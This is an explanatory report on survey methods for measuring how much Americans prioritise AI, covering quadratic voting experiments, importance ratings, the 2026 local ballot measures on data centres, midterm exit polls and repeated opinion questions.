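Quadratic voting is a budget task in which respondents use credits to buy votes for or against each proposal. Buying *n* votes on the same proposal costs *n*² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. In most of these surveys, respondents have 100 credits for about ten proposals.

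Suppose a voter ranks five issues in the order used earlier for best-worst scaling: cost of living, health care, AI, crime, taxes. With 100 credits to spend on making these issues a higher priority, the voter might buy:

| Issue | Votes | Cost in credits |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | 7 | 49 |
| Health care | 5 | 25 |
| AI | 4 | 16 |
| Crime | 3 | 9 |
| Taxes | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 100 |

Another voter with the same ranking might care almost only about prices and buy 9, 3, 2, 1 and 0 votes, for 95 credits. Best-worst scaling would give both voters the same scores, but quadratic voting shows that AI matters much more to the first voter.

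Votes can measure how much people care because each additional vote on an issue costs more than the last. The first costs 1 credit, the second 3, the third 5, and the *n*th 2*n* − 1. If each vote on the cost of living is worth 14 credits to someone, they will buy seven, because the seventh costs 13 and the eighth would cost 15. If each vote on AI is worth 8 credits to them, they will buy four. The number of votes they buy is therefore roughly proportional to what each vote is worth to them. If every vote cost one credit, people who wanted the most influence would put all their credits on their top issue. The measure of priority is the number of votes rather than the number of credits, and the two can differ considerably. In the table, the cost of living gets about three times as many credits as AI but fewer than twice as many votes.

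This reasoning comes from real decisions, in which votes affect the outcome. Survey respondents have no such incentive, so researchers have had to test whether the method works in surveys.

### Tests against conventional scales

In February 2016, Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues ran an early large test of quadratic voting with about 3,200 registered voters (*Quadratic voting in the wild*, 2017). They randomly assigned people to answer questions about ten policies in one of three ways: quadratic voting, a seven-point scale from "very strongly against" to "very strongly in favor", or the scale followed by quadratic voting.

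People seem to have compared the policies more carefully when they had a budget. They changed their answers on about 35% of the policies, compared with 8% on the ordinary scale. Among those who used both methods, 13.1% gave the strongest possible answer on at least eight of the ten policies on the scale, but only 7.2% cast three or more votes on that many policies under quadratic voting.

Few people seem to divide their credits evenly. Someone with 100 credits and ten policies could cast three votes on every policy using 90 credits, but only 1.4% cast at least three on all ten. Some people may have cast one or two votes on every policy and left the rest unspent, so even splits could have been more common than 1.4%.

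The researchers also found that fewer people than expected cast zero votes on a policy, perhaps because some used leftover credits to buy single votes on policies they had no view about. AI could receive many of these votes if a survey included it, so a pollster should be wary of treating one vote for AI as a sign of concern.

A later experiment tested whether the votes predicted what people would do. In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten surveyed 3,551 American citizens in October 2018 about ten policies, including gun control and a wall on the Mexican border. They randomly assigned each person to one of three formats: a conventional scale of support and opposition, the same scale with a rating of how important the issue was to them, or quadratic voting with 100 credits. Afterward, respondents could promise part of a $100 lottery prize, should they win it, to a group campaigning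 on guns or immigration. A few months later, some also had a chance to write to their senators about abortion and the minimum wage.

All three formats predicted behavior to some extent, but quadratic voting did so most consistently. The gap in donations between the strongest supporters and opponents of gun control was about $20 wider with quadratic voting than with the conventional scale. Adding the importance rating to the conventional scale widened the gap by about $7. Quadratic voting had almost no advantage for letters about the minimum wage.

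Some of the $20 comes from comparing the ends of two very different scales. Respondents give up nothing by choosing strong support on a conventional scale, so the top category includes many people who don't care much. The top category for quadratic voting was seven or more votes, which required at least 49 credits, so only very committed people reached it. Quadratic voting is good at finding the few people who care most about an issue, but the result doesn't show that it predicts an average person's behavior much better. Cavaillé and colleagues note that the method produced more noise as well as more information.

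The experiment also included a proposal to require equal pay for men and women, which almost everyone liked. Most people who answered on the conventional scale strongly supported it, so their answers showed little about who cared more. With quadratic voting, the share of respondents who were women rose steadily with the number of votes cast in favor. Few people oppose reducing extinction risk from AI either, so if pollsters included it among ten proposals, quadratic voting might separate the people who would give up something else for it from those who merely approve.

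Researchers have also studied which parts of the method make it effective. *I can show what I really like* compared the method with conventional scales for surveys about using limited resources. In a summary of the research, the Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022) reports that quadratic prices without a limited budget did no better than a conventional scale, and concludes that the method needs both the prices and the budget.

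Quadratic voting takes more effort from respondents than a conventional scale. In Cavaillé and colleagues' survey, people first watched a 90-second video explaining the rules, and 6% dropped out, compared with 1% for the other formats. Quarfoot and colleagues found little difference in how many people finished, but respondents rated the experience slightly lower (7.9 out of 10, against 8.5), and some complained that the credits required for extra votes stopped them from expressing how they really felt.

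Everyone also gets the same budget, however much they care about politics. Four votes for AI could come from someone who is deeply worried about AI but more worried about other issues, or from someone who is mildly interested in AI and uninterested in everything else on the list. The number of votes also depends on which issues are listed. If the pollster added nuclear war and pandemics, a person who had bought four votes for AI might buy only two, while being just as worried about AI as before.

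## Comparing survey answers with votes, donations and change over time

People can call AI a priority in a survey without giving anything up, so researchers check measures of priority against actions that require a sacrifice, such as donating money or not voting for a candidate they otherwise prefer. If people who rank AI first are no more likely than anyone else to act on it, the ranking probably measures something other than priority. Another test is whether a measure changes after events that should change it. For example, a measure of AI's priority that stayed the same after a serious AI accident would be suspect.

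Few people take actions that require much time or money, so the first test is hard to run. In YouGov's *National Pre-election Study* (2026), only 11% of 3,915 likely voters said they had been to a rally or other campaign event that year. Most people vote or consider voting, but a vote for a candidate reflects views on dozens of issues.

### Stated importance and candidate choice

To find out whether an issue's stated importance predicts votes, researchers can compare each voter's policy views with the candidates' positions. A simple model is

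support for a candidate = *a* × agreement + *b* × agreement × importance

Here "agreement" is how close the voter and the candidate are on an issue, and "importance" is how important the voter says the issue is. If *b* is above zero, agreement counts for more among people who call the issue important, as it should.

Studies have reached different conclusions about *b*. Jon Krosnick found in *The Role of Attitude Importance in Social Evaluation* (1988) that Americans' views on a policy were more closely tied to their preferences among presidential candidates when they considered the policy important. Thomas Leeper and Joshua Robison found little sign of such an effect in *More Important, but for What Exactly?* (2020). Even a positive *b* may not mean that the issue influenced people's votes, because people who already like a candidate may adopt the candidate's position on issues they care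 about, or assume that the candidate agrees with them.

The randomized experiment by Cavaillé and colleagues, in which quadratic voting predicted donations better than conventional ratings did, gives stronger evidence, but it didn't include a ranking or an open-ended question. RePass found that open answers helped explain votes, but used an election survey without random assignment. These studies therefore don't show which of the three common formats (ratings, rankings and open-ended questions) predicts behavior best.

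Donations are also an imperfect check on survey answers about AI risk, because someone who ranks extinction risk near the top of their priorities may never have heard of a group that works on it.

### Local votes on data centers

On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on AI's most visible local effect. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted 47 local measures on data centers in 10 states. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. (Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections, counted 41 contests and 40 such wins.)

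The tendency to agree can't explain these results. In 13 of the measures, a yes vote meant allowing a data center, and voters rejected all 13. In Wilmington, Ohio, for example, about 80% of voters chose to overturn four city council decisions to rezone land for a data center, although the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed. Voters clearly paid attention to what "yes" meant, even though the measures were not matched pairs like the statements in a reverse-keying experiment.

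The results were also close to poll findings. In the NBC News exit poll, 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community. The match may be partly luck, since the places that voted were not typical of the country, and in several of them residents had a particular project to object to.

Opposition to data centers was much higher closer to home. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in the state and 65% in their own town. The ballot wording may have mattered too. The restrictive side averaged 76% in the 38 measures that used the words "data center" and 64% in the nine that didn't. But the wording wasn't assigned at random, and several of the nine were general rules on planning or large developments, which some people could have opposed for reasons unrelated to AI.

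A local ballot measure has the same limitation as an agreement item. People could vote against a data center without giving up lower prices or better health care, though they might lose some local jobs and tax revenue. The landslides are therefore strong evidence that people opposed data centers, but weak evidence of how high they would rank the issue among their priorities, and even weaker evidence of concern about extinction. In a survey by the polling firm TrueDot, higher electricity bills were the leading worry about data centers, at 23%, while 15% cited harms from AI.

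### What voters said had influenced them

Surveys around the midterms gave very different estimates of how much AI and data centers mattered to votes for candidates:

| Survey | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| TrueDot, direct question | Candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
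| TrueDot, after a yes-or-no question | Candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote "a lot" or "some" | 33% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers were "crucial" | About 25% |
| NBC News, October | AI data centers were the country's most important issue | 3% |
| TrueDot | Data centers were the most important issue in their vote | 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | AI drove their vote | 1% |

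The AP Voter Poll surveyed about 80,000 voters, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), so chance hardly affects its figure of 25%. That figure is also close to the 23% in the NBC exit poll who called AI and data centers crucial. Another 33% in the NBC poll called them a major factor, which brings the total to 56%. Most of the difference between 56% and 25% therefore comes from whether "major" counts.

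The 56% is less impressive beside the other issues in the exit poll. Government corruption was a crucial or major factor for 90% of voters, the cost of living for 89%, the war in Iran for 74% and immigration enforcement for 73%. Including AI, voters rated an average of nearly four of these five issues as crucial or major.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters, but it's unclear how many were thinking about AI itself rather than their electricity bills. American networks have shared exit-poll interviews in past elections, so the CBS and NBC figures may not be independent.

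TrueDot's two figures come from a randomized test of wording. TrueDot asked half of its 1,952 registered voters how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote. It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only those who said yes were then asked how much. The 24-point gap is far larger than the margin of error, which would be about ±4 points without weighting. Lundry concludes that many people say an issue had some influence when asked how much it mattered, but say it had none when first asked whether it mattered at all.

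The lower figure isn't necessarily the true one. Some people may have said no because data centers had only helped to confirm a choice they had already made. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in low numbers because it needs data centers. But this can't explain the gap, because both halves were part of the same survey.

Even an honest voter may not know why they voted as they did. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but they explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and none of them mentioned position. Voters have more real differences to base a choice on than those shoppers did, but they also have a wider range of respectable reasons to give afterward.

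An issue changes a person's vote only if they would have voted differently without it. A lifelong Democrat who sincerely calls data centers crucial may have been certain to vote Democratic anyway. In the CBS exit poll, 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans opposed having a data center in their community, and most of those Republicans still voted for Republicans. CBS News writes that the opposition benefited Democrats, since most opponents voted for them. But that would also be true if the issue had changed nobody's vote, because Democrats were more likely to oppose data centers.

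A Hart Research poll has the same weakness. It gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). But in a survey of 3,000 midterm voters by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, people also considered Democrats more focused than Republicans on health care (by 21 points) and the cost of living (by 20). The advantage on data centers may just have been part of a broader Democratic advantage across issues.

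Campaign advertising shows which messages politicians believed would work. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found ads about holding technology companies accountable in 136 races for Congress or governor, estimated to cost up to $60 million. From 2020 to 2024, Democrats and their allies ran only two ads that mentioned Big Tech. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the power of these companies, argues that campaigns would not have spent so much without first testing the message. That is reasonable, but campaigns also copy one another. The most common ads also linked the companies to the cost of living or corruption.

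Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). This doesn't show that the ads failed, since candidates in difficult races may have been more likely to run them. Reason suggests another explanation, that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, leaving voters little to choose between.

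### How a low-ranked issue can change votes

An issue's effect on a vote depends both on how much it matters to the voter and on how different the candidates seem. In a simple model, a voter adds up the following for every issue and chooses the candidate with the higher total:

importance of the issue × candidate's advantage on it

Suppose the cost of living has an importance of 10 for a voter and AI has an importance of 2. The voter thinks the Republican is slightly better on the cost of living, an advantage of 0.1, and sees no difference on AI. The Republican leads by 1 point (10 × 0.1). If an ad then convinces the voter that the Democrat is much better on AI, an advantage of 0.8, the Democrat gains 1.6 points and wins the vote, even though AI is still a fifth as important to this voter as the cost of living. Another ad about the cost of living might have achieved less, because most voters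 have heard both parties' views on it many times.

This may be why AI messages did well in tests by Blue Rose Research, although the firm ranked AI only 29th of 39 issues. Blue Rose combined experiments on more than 1,000 social media and influencer-style videos from January 2025 to March 2026, measuring how much each video increased support for Democrats. It found that "AI-specific populism" raised support more than other topics did. The presentation plots each video's effect as a dot on a chart but gives no average effect in points, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

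The example script in the presentation also promises far more than AI policy. It warns that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, then promises a new job to anyone who loses theirs to AI, with their income protected up to $250,000. It also promises to guarantee families' health care, protect their housing, and make corporations and billionaires pay. Many voters would like such a plan whatever the threat to their jobs. Blue Rose could find out how much AI adds to the script's appeal by testing the same plan with a recession as the threat.

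Mentioning AI in a question may make an existing fear more vivid. In another of the firm's surveys, 56% of people were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned about this happening for any reason. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, since "any reason" includes AI.

Blue Rose works for Democratic campaigns and progressive groups, so it has a commercial reason to present its message tests as useful. It also has a reason to get them right, since its clients can lose elections if they spend money on the wrong message. A bigger problem is that people in a survey watch a video to the end and answer immediately, whereas in a campaign they might scroll past it, or see an opponent's reply and forget both over the following weeks.

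Candidate-choice experiments come closer to the decision voters face. Respondents choose between two fictional candidates whose party and positions on several issues vary at random. If candidates who support mandatory safety tests for AI win 54% of these choices and those who oppose them win 46%, supporting the tests raises a candidate's chance of being chosen by 8 percentage points on average. The pollster can compare this with the effect of positions on health care or immigration. Because the candidates are invented, respondents can't have adopted the candidates' positions beforehand.

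These experiments have their own weakness, because the result depends on which positions the researcher compares. Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026) reports that midterm voters favored more regulation against AI's risks by 48 points, compared with 36 points for the progressive position on health care. A fictional candidate who opposed all AI regulation might therefore lose many votes. In a real race, both candidates might support some regulation, and the issue would then change few votes.

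Such lopsided support didn't make AI a leading issue. When voters in the same survey picked the five issues that mattered most to their vote for Congress, 60% picked inflation and the cost of living and 34% picked health care. AI isn't among the leading issues listed in *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026). Cygnal, a Republican firm, found a similar contrast after the election. AI came last among the things that drove votes, but when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

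### Which measures have moved since 2023

Only repeated questions can show whether opinion has changed, because a new wording or list can shift a result by more than several years of events. These four come from different formats:

| Repeated question | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI ending the human race (YouGov) | 46%, April 2023 | 43%, November 2023 |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 52%, August 2023 | 50%, June 2025 |
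| Technology as the most important problem (Gallup) | 1%, December 2025 | 1%, September 2026 |
| AI among the country's two biggest issues (Echelon Insights) | 3%, April 2026 | 4%, July 2026 |

None of them shows a clear change, but other measures did rise. AP-NORC found that Americans became more concerned about AI's environmental impact over the year to September 2026, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). Parks (2026) reports in *Data center popularity low across the political spectrum* that opposition to data centers near people's homes grew across the political spectrum between January and July. AI's importance also rose more than any other issue's in Blue Rose's ranking over the year to early 2026.

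The largest rise may be in the share of Americans who list AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction, from about 7% to about a quarter, but the figures show a trend only if both surveys asked the question the same way. Even then, the change would be in what people believe about the risk rather than in how much priority they give it.

The measures cover different periods, so format may not explain why some rose and others stayed flat. YouGov's two polls came before most of the growth in data centers, while local opposition rose during it. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes a Washington Post analysis in which candidates' online posts about data centers also changed over that period, from mostly positive in 2024 to significantly negative in 2026. A measure of local opposition that responds to events should therefore have risen.

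It is harder to tell whether data centers also rose as a top issue. Reason argues that even the 3% in NBC's October poll was a sharp increase, because nobody would have named data centers in 2024. That is plausible, but the 2024 figure is a guess rather than a survey result.

Questions about the single most important issue are also poor at detecting growing concern about small issues. If two unweighted polls of 1,200 people found 1% and then 2% naming AI, the increase would have a margin of error of about ±1 point, so the doubling could be due to chance. On a rating question with a result of 35%, the margin for a change would be about ±4 points, so a rise of about one-ninth, to 39%, would be detectable. A pollster who relied only on the most important problem question could miss years of growing concern about AI among people who still put the cost of living first.
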